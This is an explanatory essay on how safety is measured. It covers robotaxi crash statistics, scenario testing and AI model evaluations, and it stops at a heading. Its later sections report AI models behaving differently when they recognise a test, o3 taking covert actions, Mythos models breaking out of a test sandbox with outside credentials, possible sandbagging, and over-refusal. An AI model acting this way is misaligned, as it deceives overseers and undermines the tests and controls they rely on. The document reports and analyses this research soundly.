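Road deaths are rare, but injuries and airbag deployments are common enough to measure in a large fleet within a few years, and human drivers provide a baseline. Most public claims about the safety of self-driving cars are therefore based on the ratio of the fleet's crashes per mile to those of human drivers. Axios likens being better than a human driver to a teenager's driving test.

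Comparing an autonomous system's crash rate with that of human drivers requires only a count of crashes and a count of miles for each. Most of the work, and most of the disputes, concern whether the system's counts and the human counts cover the same things.

### From crash counts to a ratio

The American road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires operators of automated cars to report any contact that allegedly causes damage or injury, but human drivers often don't call the police about a scraped bumper. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reports with vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. Comparing all of Waymo's reported collisions with police records of human drivers' crashes would make the robotaxis look much worse than they are.

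The definition of a crash can change the human rate more than tenfold. *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers* (Jäger, Krolo and Jäger, 2025) uses a study of ride-hail drivers in San Francisco who had one crash every 15,414 miles, or about 65 per million miles. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have about four police-reported crashes per million miles. In their first 1.2 million miles in San Francisco, Waymo's driverless cars crashed about a quarter as often as the ride-hail drivers. The figure falls to an eighth if only crashes that the car caused count, but Jäger and colleagues judged fault themselves from the crash reports. In its own comparisons, Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and concentrates on those with an injury or a deployed airbag.

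Both rates also need to use the same unit, either crashes or crashed vehicles. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, although each driver crashed after 100. A robotaxi that crashes after 100 miles has done no worse than either driver, but it looks twice as dangerous when compared with one crash per 200 miles. Waymo avoids this by counting crashed vehicles for both robotaxis and human drivers. Nationally, human drivers have 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

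The human miles should come from streets similar to those where the autonomous cars drive. Waymo uses police records and mileage estimates from the counties where it operates, excludes freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Location matters a great deal, because the resulting human rate of injury crashes is 6.7 per million miles in San Francisco and just under 2 in Phoenix.

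Waymo then corrects the human injury crash rate for crashes that aren't reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. The true share may vary by city. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would still be 74%, instead of 82%.

The last step is to calculate an uncertainty interval for the ratio. The human count covers billions of miles, so nearly all the random error comes from the much smaller robotaxi count.

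### Waymo's record

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven with nobody at the wheel. Waymo produced the study, which appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The biggest improvement over human drivers was at intersections, where the cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles (95% interval: 87–99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

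Waymo's fleet had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. The table compares its crash counts with the number of crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The intervals are simple calculations from those counts and treat the human benchmark as exact.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
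| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injury, collision with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Injury, collision with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The first row shows how an interval works with a small count. Because of chance, a fleet that had three serious crashes could have a true rate that would produce anywhere from fewer than one to nearly nine over the same distance. Dividing those limits by the 58 crashes expected at the human rate gives between 1% and 15% of that rate. The count could still rise, because Waymo needs a police report to classify an injury as serious and marks the case as "unknown" if it can't get one in time. But even six serious crashes would be 90% fewer than expected.

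A comparison of Waymo with human drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, carries particular weight because a company's study of its own product invites suspicion. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh et al., 2026) covered the years 2021 to 2024 and found that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers'. Collision Repair Mag reports that Waymo had 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in almost 50 million driverless miles, while human drivers had 900,509 in about 222 billion miles. At the human rate, there would have been about 203 crashes over Waymo's distance. Allowing for random error in the count of 64, the reduction is between roughly 60% and 76%.

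The injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as Waymo's own figure. The overall crash rate varied more by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* puts it 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin result means little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the average human rate for the four cities, that distance would produce about two crashes, so one more or one fewer would change the result substantially.

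The analysis was independent, but Waymo supplied both the mileage and the crash reports, and the researchers had to decide from its written accounts which crashes a human driver would have reported to the police. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model apply the same kind of test to accounts from all operators. The model labelled 7.5% of injury crashes as not worth reporting because the written account never mentioned the injury, which appeared only in another field of the form. An analyst who relied on the accounts alone would therefore undercount the robotaxis' crashes, but the error seems too small to explain a 68% difference.

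Jang's preprint also shows that driverless cars crash in different ways from human drivers, a comparison that doesn't require mileage data. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle. For human drivers, the two are equally common. This fits Waymo's figures, in which rear-end crashes have fallen least and now account for nearly half of all injury crashes.

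Empty cars complicate the comparison of injuries, because about half of the driverless crashes in Jang's data happened with no passenger on board. Somebody was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes he compared and in 66% of the human ones, and he estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of this gap. Waymo has a good reply, which is that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. Injuries avoided because a car was empty are also a real reduction in harm, though they don't make the ride safer for a passenger.

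### Too few miles to compare deaths

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, published in 2026, gives the American death rate as about 1.34 per 100 million miles in 2022. At that rate, 271.3 million miles would lead to 3.6 deaths. If nobody had died in a crash involving a Waymo car, the company could now use the failure-free bound to claim with 95% confidence that its death rate was below the national one.

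People have died in crashes involving Waymo vehicles. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck and killed him. The other comparisons included crashes regardless of fault, so both deaths count here too. Waymo's "serious injury or worse" category, which includes fatal crashes, contains three crashes, so probably two or three were fatal.

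A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have two or fewer deaths over this distance about 30% of the time, and three or fewer about half the time. The record is therefore still too short to show whether Waymo's cars are more or less deadly than human drivers. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles, so it publishes no separate comparison of fatal crashes. If its cars are really half as deadly as human drivers, Waymo would need about 700 million miles for an even chance of showing it.

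The national rate is also a rough benchmark. It is too high for city streets because it includes fast rural roads, where crashes kill more often. In another respect it is too low, since it counts each death once, while a count of crashed vehicles would include every vehicle involved. The large drop in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but that expectation is an inference from one kind of crash to another.

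### Tesla's figures

For years, Tesla has published figures for Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, that look even better than Waymo's. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot in use, compared with a US average of one for every 702,000 miles. That would make Autopilot about nine times as safe as ordinary driving.

The two crash rates in this comparison include different kinds of crashes. Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint went off. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot in 2024, it noted that only 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag going off. Comparing airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes would therefore make one of two identical groups of cars appear to crash more than five times as often as the other.

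Drivers mostly use Autopilot on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, but Tesla's quarterly figures did not separate miles by type of road. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (2023), Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, estimated the missing breakdown. After he adjusted earlier Tesla figures for road type and driver age, most of Autopilot's apparent advantage disappeared.

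Even a perfectly adjusted crash record couldn't show how Autopilot would do alone, because a person supervises it and takes over when it makes a mistake. Tesla does count a crash if Autopilot switched off less than five seconds before it, but the record still measures the person and the software together. Tesla also runs robotaxis, but the IIHS researchers could compare only Waymo with human drivers, because no other company had published enough mileage data.

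Outsiders can't tell from the published figures whether Autopilot's crash rate is higher or lower than that of similar drivers on similar roads.

### Which human?

The average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Jacobs makes this criticism of the IIHS study in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety*. British law sets a higher standard, that of a careful and competent driver.

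Waymo argues that the human average is the right benchmark for measuring how its cars affect today's roads. It also points out that nobody knows how many miles sober people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. This answer is reasonable, but a passenger who would otherwise have driven sober wants to know whether the robotaxi drives more safely than she does.

If careful, sober drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, they would have had about 512 over the distance Waymo drove, and Waymo's 183 would still be about 64% fewer. Under the same assumption, the 35% reduction that IIHS found for all police-reportable crashes in San Francisco would disappear. Comparing Waymo only with people driving newer cars changes the results less. In a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer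 than people driving cars from 2018 to 2021.

Some differences in driving conditions remain. Jacobs reports that half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with a speed limit below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of the human ones. Serious injuries are less likely on slow streets, whoever is driving. Waymo also can't adjust its benchmark for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. This probably makes the comparison less favorable to its cars if they do a disproportionate amount of their driving late at night, when human drivers crash more often.

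To assess a single event, Waymo compares its car with a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before impact, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. The model starts from the robotaxi's actual speed, so it doesn't account for the fact that a careful driver might have been going more slowly outside a school at drop-off time.

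### Harms that an average hides

Positive risk balance requires only that total harm go down, and Koopman and Widen argue in "Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles" that this isn't enough. Suppose a fleet prevents ten deaths among people in cars and causes two more among pedestrians. Total deaths fall by eight, but pedestrians, who never chose to ride in a robotaxi, now bear more of the risk. Koopman and Widen would call a system safe only if it satisfies every constraint that society places on it. These constraints include lowering total risk, not shifting risk onto vulnerable people, and not driving negligently. A human driver who runs a red light and kills somebody can't use her good record as a defence, and Koopman and Widen see no reason to allow a computer driver that defence.

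Waymo's figures show no shift of risk onto pedestrians or cyclists as a whole, but the benefit is uneven. In the four cities with the necessary data, crashes that set off an airbag in Waymo's own car were 95% below the human benchmark. Subtracting these from all airbag crashes shows that crashes in which airbags went off only in other vehicles were about half as common as expected. The robotaxi's passengers therefore seem to benefit most. For smaller groups, such as children or people in wheelchairs, the counts are too low to show a shift in either direction.

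An average crash rate can also hide a new kind of harm. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A human driver would very probably have known that someone was under the car. One such case hardly changes the crash rate, but every car in the fleet ran the same software and could have made the same mistake.

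Waymo's reported school bus violations do not appear in the table of crash figures because they injured nobody. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. By late November 2025, the school district in Austin had recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its stopped buses. NHTSA opened an investigation, and in December Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars. The district continued to record violations after the recall, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own investigation.

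A defender of positive risk balance can answer that human drivers are no better. Surveys of American bus drivers suggest that they illegally pass stopped school buses tens of millions of times a year, and it isn't obvious that Waymo's rate per mile was higher. But a company can correct a fault in every car at once, which isn't possible with human drivers, so regulators have good reason to demand the correction however the fleet compares on average. They did the same in May 2025, when Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars after minor collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers.

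Crash rates per mile also don't account for changes in how much people travel. If robotaxis are cheap, people may travel more. Waymo argues that this would cancel the benefit only if total driving rose by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. Waymo understates its argument, because a fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced before injuries increased. The comparison is less favourable when a robotaxi replaces a train journey, because trains are much safer than cars.

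### Releasing a car before the record exists

A company can compare its crashes with those of human drivers only after its cars have been on the road, so the comparison can't justify the first driverless mile. Waymo says its crash statistics do not establish that its cars are "safe enough", and it relies on release criteria and a safety case to support that claim before it releases each new version. Its statistics also combine many versions of the software, because splitting the miles between them would leave too few crashes for a useful comparison. A strong record is evidence that the company's process for approving releases has worked so far, but only indirect evidence about its latest version.

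Waiting for better evidence also does harm, which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND tried to estimate in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They modelled American road deaths over several decades under three policies, which allow self-driving cars on the road once they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. Since nobody knew how quickly people would adopt the cars or how quickly the cars would improve, Kalra and Groves ran the model for hundreds of possible futures.

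The early release saved more lives in nearly all of them over the first 15 years and in all of them over the long run, often by hundreds of thousands. Slightly safer cars save few lives at first, but releasing them early means that people adopt them sooner and developers learn from more driving, so much safer cars arrive earlier too. The chief executive of the Governors Highway Safety Association makes a related complaint in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human*, that people expect automated cars to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' safety record.

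The model assumes that the cars are 10% safer than human drivers when they are released. RAND's earlier report, which Kalra also co-wrote, found that showing even a 20% reduction in deaths would take billions of miles of driving. A regulator who followed the early-release policy could easily approve a car that was more dangerous than human drivers and not find out for years. Kalra and Groves also recognise that the public may not react to crashes as calmly as the model assumes. If early deaths turned people against the technology, an early release could delay the arrival of safer cars.

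Koopman and Widen's objections can be reconciled with this argument. Waymo's cars kept running while it worked on the school bus problem, so there were options besides accepting an imperfect fleet and having none. The harm caused by waiting is a strong argument against keeping a fleet off the road until it is nearly perfect, but a much weaker one against requiring a company to fix a fault it knows about, or to keep its cars away from school buses until it has.

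## Scenario tests and model evaluations

Ordinary test driving before a release helps a developer little because most miles are uneventful. If a child runs into the road once in a million miles, a tester who wants to see the car react a hundred times can either drive 100 million miles or pull a dummy into the car's path a hundred times. Similarly, developers of AI models can either wait for dangerous requests to turn up among ordinary ones or write some themselves.

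Choosing the tests lets a developer examine dangerous situations with little effort. But the share of tests the system fails then depends on which tests the developer chose, so it doesn't measure how often the system will fail in use.

### The scenario catalogue

A scenario describes how a traffic situation develops over time. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) lists four levels of detail. A functional scenario is in plain words, such as "a car cuts in from the right in the rain", and an abstract scenario puts this into a form a computer can read. A logical scenario adds ranges, for example that the other car is 5 to 40 metres ahead and up to 30 km/h slower. A concrete scenario fixes every value, say 12 metres and 15 km/h, and testers can run it in a simulator or on a test track.

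Engineers keep a catalogue of scenarios and add to it as they study crash reports and recorded driving. ISO 21448, the standard for dangers that cars can pose even when nothing has broken, sorts scenarios into four areas.

| | Known to the engineers | Unknown to the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | A pedestrian crosses in daylight and the car stops | An odd situation that the car would handle well |
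| **Hazardous** | Low sun blinds the camera at a junction | A lorry carrying traffic lights, which the car would mistake for working ones |

Engineers deal with a known hazard by changing the car or restricting where it drives. They also search for unknown hazards so that they can deal with those the same way. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) describes the aim as reducing both known and unknown hazards with every round of work. Unknown hazards are harder to reduce because nobody can list them.

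### When to stop, and what risk is left

Testers can't run every concrete scenario. A logical scenario with ten variables that can each take ten values has 10 billion combinations, which would take more than 300 years to simulate at one per second. Testers therefore set a coverage target, such as trying every pair of values at least once, and stop when they reach it.

Zhao and colleagues object that such targets are partly arbitrary. Speed is continuous, so testers have to divide it into steps, and a catalogue that covers 100% of the 10 km/h steps may cover only half of the 5 km/h steps. Coverage also measures which situations the testers have tried, not how likely the car is to crash in the next one.

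To estimate that likelihood, testers need to know how often each kind of scenario occurs in real traffic. The overall probability of failure in a random scenario is

θ = θ₁w₁ + θ₂w₂ + … + θₙwₙ

where θᵢ is the probability of failure in logical scenario i and wᵢ is that scenario's share of real driving. Suppose a car fails in 0.5% of cut-ins and 0.001% of everything else, and cut-ins make up 2% of what it meets. Its overall failure probability is then about 0.011%. A tester who ran equal numbers of both and simply counted failures would get 0.25%, more than twenty times as high.

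A pass rate on a scenario catalogue is an estimate of risk only if testers make two corrections. They have to weight each scenario by its share of real driving, which is hard to measure and changes when a city opens a new road or digs up an old one. They also have to correct for their tendency to pick the most difficult parameter values within each logical scenario.

### Finding and fixing faults

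Scenario tests might still make the car safer, because engineers fix the faults they find. Zhao and colleagues adapt a model from software testing to compare scenario tests with random driving. In the model, the car has one fault, and engineers remove it completely if any test exposes it.

Suppose the fault causes a failure in one of every 10,000 random scenarios, and testers can run 10,000 tests. If they choose scenarios at random, as in ordinary driving, the probability that they miss the fault is (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 37%. If they instead divide the tests equally among 100 logical scenarios, that probability depends on where the fault is.

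- If it affects only a rare situation that makes up 0.1% of driving, it must cause a failure in a tenth of those cases. A hundred tests of that situation will almost certainly find it.
- If it affects only a common situation that makes up 10% of driving, it causes a failure in just one case in a thousand. A hundred tests will miss it about 90% of the time, whereas random driving would have given that situation about a thousand tests.

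Scenario tests are better than random driving at finding faults that appear in rare situations, though random driving can be better for common situations. The number of faults found is a poor measure of progress because many faults are so rare that fixing them barely makes the car safer.

### How far to trust a simulator

Most scenario tests take place in simulators, which may not accurately reproduce details such as how rain on a camera lens scatters light. Zhao and colleagues propose checking whether a simulator's estimate of the failure rate is close to the estimate from the road. Testers choose a tolerance and a confidence level in advance, and the simulator passes if they can say with that level of confidence that the two estimates differ by no more than the tolerance.

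In one example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%). To pass, the simulator must match the road rate to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. It fails because the calculation gives only about 83% confidence. Engineers then improve the simulator, which produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios and passes. Testers run another 50,000 simulated scenarios, which put the simulated rate between 2.7% and 3.0%. Adding the 2-point tolerance at both ends puts the road rate between 0.7% and 5.0%, with 90% confidence.

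The 500 road scenarios alone give a narrower 90% interval, about 2.1% to 4.7%, so the 50,000 runs did not make the estimate more precise. A smaller tolerance would help, but with only 500 road scenarios no simulator could pass at a tolerance much below 1.6 percentage points, because the road estimate is itself that uncertain. The example is only an illustration, and the paper calls for better statistical models for this last step. But it suggests that simulation can't replace much of the road data needed to estimate overall risk, though simulation can still find faults.

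Failure rates in simulation and in the real world may also be equal even though the failures differ. A simulator could produce some near misses that would not really happen and fail to reproduce an equal number of real ones, and the second error is much more dangerous.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

The Good–Turing rule gives an estimate of how often a car will meet hazards that are missing from the catalogue, provided that the scenarios are a random sample. The rule goes back to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good's wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) mentions that the same estimate helps geneticists decide how many more genomes to sequence.

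Suppose engineers sample 10,000 scenarios at random from real traffic and sort the hazards in them into types. Some types appear many times, and 12 appear exactly once. The rule estimates the probability that the next scenario will show a hazard of a new type as

N₁ / n = 12 / 10,000 = 0.12%

where N₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and n is the size of the sample.

This works because the order of a random sample doesn't matter, so any of the 10,000 scenarios could have come last. The last scenario would have shown a new type of hazard only if its type appeared nowhere else in the sample, which is true of 12 of the scenarios. About 12 in 10,000 is therefore a fair estimate of the chance that the next scenario will show a new type. A type with probability p contributes p(1 − p)^(n−1) to the average of N₁/n and p(1 − p)^n to the true average chance of seeing a new type. For rare types,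 these are almost equal.

If a fleet meets 10,000 such scenarios a day, it will meet hazards missing from the sample about 12 times a day. This estimate is uncertain because N₁ is small, and it doesn't show how many new types there are or whether the car would handle them. It also depends on how finely the engineers sort hazards. If they count deer, dogs and escaped horses separately instead of as "animal on the road", more types will appear only once.

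A hazard that engineers have seen once may be nearly as big a problem as one they have never seen. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains that Good and Turing's result also covers types that have appeared any given number of times. For types seen once, the estimate of their combined probability is twice the number of types seen twice, divided by the number of observations, n. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies this idea to machine learning to estimate how often a system will meet situations for which it has too few examples. A developer could then set the system not to act in those situations.

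The rule doesn't work on hand-picked scenarios. If an engineer writes ten variants of every hazard she can think of, no type appears exactly once, so the rule gives a 0% chance of anything new. If she writes one scenario for each hazard, the rule gives 100%. Neither number measures how likely a new hazard is in traffic, because both depend only on how she wrote the catalogue. A company that uses the rule has to keep its random sample separate from the scenarios it selects for difficulty.

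*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns of a problem that Koopman and Widen also raise, a "heavy tail" of hazards that are each very rare. Suppose there are 100,000 types of hazard and each occurs once in 100 million scenarios. A car then meets one of them in every 1,000 scenarios on average. A sample of 10,000 scenarios will contain about ten, nearly always of different types. If engineers fix all ten, they remove one ten-thousandth of the danger, and the next sample will contain about ten new ones. No practical amount of searching would empty the unknown hazardous area, although all the evidence from known hazards might look good. The paper therefore calls it essential to keep monitoring the cars after release, which ISO 21448 also covers.

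### From a sample of prompts to millions of users

For an AI model, the equivalent of a scenario is a prompt, the text or other input that a user gives it. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. If a company takes 1,000 prompts at random from real use and the model answers all of them harmlessly, the company can use the failure-free bound to claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of such prompts lead to harmful answers.

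At 10 million prompts a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 harmful answers a day. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. To claim that the model gives less than one harmful answer a day on average, the company would need to test about 30 million random prompts without a failure, and a person or a program would have to check every answer.

As with test miles, the bound applies only to prompts like those in the sample. A model's answers to a thousand questions about cooking and spreadsheets are little evidence of how it would respond to a suicidal teenager or behave with access to a company's email.

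The bound doesn't apply to adversarial users, because they don't pick prompts at random. Suppose only one prompt in a billion gets past a model's safeguards. A random test would almost certainly miss such a prompt, but an attacker who finds one can send it repeatedly and post it online for others to use. For people who use that prompt, the failure rate is then close to 100%, even though the average over all possible prompts is still one in a billion.

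*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) aims to get more information from a small sample of prompts. A model's answers vary, so a prompt it refused once may produce a harmful answer on another attempt. If the chance is 1% per attempt, a single test will probably miss it, but a hundred attempts will produce at least one harmful answer about 63% of the time. The paper measures this per-attempt chance, the "elicitation probability", for every prompt in the sample. This shows which prompts are close to producing a harmful answer and which are far from it, even if none has produced one yet.

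They then look at how the probability grows among the most dangerous prompts. Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 typically works once in 10⁸ attempts, and the most dangerous in 1,000 works once in 10⁴. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4, and the method assumes it will halve again each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The most dangerous prompt in 10,000 should then work once in 10² attempts, and the most dangerous in 100,000 once in ten. A company could therefore use a sample of 1,000 prompts to forecast serious trouble in a larger release.

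Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and the base versions from which Anthropic had trained them. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. Forecasts that were too low, which are the dangerous kind, occurred 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

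A factor of ten is a wide margin, but in many of these cases a plain count of failures would have shown nothing. The method assumes that the sample and the later prompts come from the same source. Real attackers learn from their failures, unlike the simulated ones in this test, so they may find prompts far worse than the forecast.

### When a model recognises the test

Testing assumes that a system will behave in use as it did in the test. This assumption can fail with an AI model, which may detect that a situation looks artificial and change its behavior, even if nobody intended it to. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently in emissions tests, but only because engineers had programmed them to.

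In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's model o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from its user. In tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested. They could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

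Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. Anthropic used an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity to review transcripts of its automated behaviour tests. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 reports scores of 6 or more for 43% of that model's transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

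cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the card hardly estimates how the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction or size. This is the more important number. A model that notices every test and behaves identically in all of them would cause no problem, while one that notices only the tests of serious misconduct could be very dangerous.

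Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment. Most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 may be better behaved, or it may have inferred from the easy way out that the sandbox was probably a test. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's frequent suspicion that it is being tested makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

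Between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, the rate of sandbox-breaking fell by more than four fifths, while measured awareness of being tested rose by only one percentage point. This is some reason for optimism, because greater awareness doesn't look like the main explanation for the drop. But the two measurements come from different tests, and a model could be far more suspicious in a leaky sandbox than in an ordinary conversation.

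OpenAI's models show a similar trend. According to the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and did about equally well on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that equal scores then mean the newer model behaves worse, since he expects evaluations of newer models to be more misleading. That is plausible if models that are aware of being tested behave better in tests than in use, but the evidence for this is mixed.

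OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often engaged in "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about what a test is meant to detect. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this surprising, and suggests that the behavior depends on what the model thinks the test is for. For example, a model may try to get around an obstacle in a test because it takes the obstacle for part of a puzzle, but leave a similar one alone in a customer's system. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for ranking models even where they gave the wrong rate of respecting warnings.

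Developers try to make their tests more realistic. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them, while another model simulates the tools that the new model tries to use. Small inconsistencies in the simulation can still reveal that it is a test, and more capable models are better at spotting them. OpenAI therefore also monitors its models during real work, where there is no test to recognise. However, monitoring misses some failures, and companies would prefer to find the worst ones before release.

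Nobody knows how often models recognise a test without showing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

### What a safety score measures

A model that behaves the same in tests and in use can still get a misleading score if the evaluation counts the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) points out that "safer than its predecessor" means only that a model scored better on evaluations that somebody built. Most of its advice is about making sure the score measures harm.

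Many evaluations count refusals. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes Anthropic's example of conversations about suicide. A model that refuses every question on the subject gets a perfect score, yet it gives a person in crisis neither the support nor the directions to human help that they need. In biology and cybersecurity, a good answer often helps with the legitimate part of a request and leaves out the details that would enable an attack, but a count of refusals treats that answer as a failure.

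Anthropic recommends also measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests. Scale AI's *Fortress* contains more than 1,000 prompts that experts wrote to get past a model's safeguards. It measures this over-refusal by pairing each malicious prompt with a similar harmless one. A model that refuses everything then gets the best possible score for risk and the worst for over-refusal. This is a clear improvement, although somebody still has to decide how many refusals of harmless requests are acceptable to prevent one dangerous answer.

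Tests that use single questions also miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Business Standard describes an example from Anthropic's post in which a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question seems innocent, but together they amount to preparing a romance scam. Anthropic has a second model play the user and reply to the tested model, which fails if any of its answers is inappropriate. A longer conversation gives the tested model more chances to fail, so a failure rate per conversation can't be compared with one per question.

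Test scores can also mislead because a model may have seen the questions in its training data, or because the AI models that companies use as judges can overlook harmful details or prefer longer answers. Anthropic recommends that developers use fresh questions, check the judges against human experts and report statistical uncertainty. If an old model fails on five prompts out of 1,000 and a new one fails on two, there are seven failures in total. Even if the models were equally safe, those failures would split at least this favourably to the new one nearly a quarter of the time.

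These recommendations are sensible, but none of them removes the limits of a sample. Even a perfectly designed set of 1,000 conversations would cover only a small part of what users will try, and Anthropic's simulated users may be less inventive than real ones.

### What evaluations can establish

Evaluations give the strongest evidence when a model fails. One reproducible example of a model giving working instructions for an attack refutes the claim that its safeguards always prevent this. The tester can find the prompt by any method and doesn't need a random sample or a confidence level. Anthropic's sandbox tests refuted any claim that Mythos 5 would stay inside a leaky sandbox. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 showed that the new models were easier to manipulate into harmful answers than earlier ones, and the company adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. A failure can also be misleading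 if the model was only playing along with an obvious fiction, but a developer can investigate a failure much more easily than the absence of one.

Passing a test is better evidence that a model can't do something than that it won't. A model that behaved well in testing might still misbehave on the next prompt. But if skilled testers switch off the safeguards and give the model good tools and many attempts, and it still can't complete the easier steps of a dangerous task, an ordinary user is unlikely to get it to complete the whole task. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes, "with some uncertainty", that the model could help somebody with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

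A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability can turn out to be wrong when somebody finds a better way to use the same model. The claim also holds only if the model tried to do well on the test. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, describes Anthropic's concern that a model could "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, perhaps to make its release more likely. A developer who relies on a low score therefore needs separate evidence that the model was doing its best.

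*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for concluding that their models aren't too dangerous, usually without explaining why, even when the models seem to score well on tests of dangerous capabilities, as they often do. A model that scores well on a biology test may still be safe, because answering questions is easier than working in a laboratory. But the company has to make that argument, and readers would have more reason to believe it if the company had stated before the test which score would change its conclusion.

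## Safety cases: proof by structured argument

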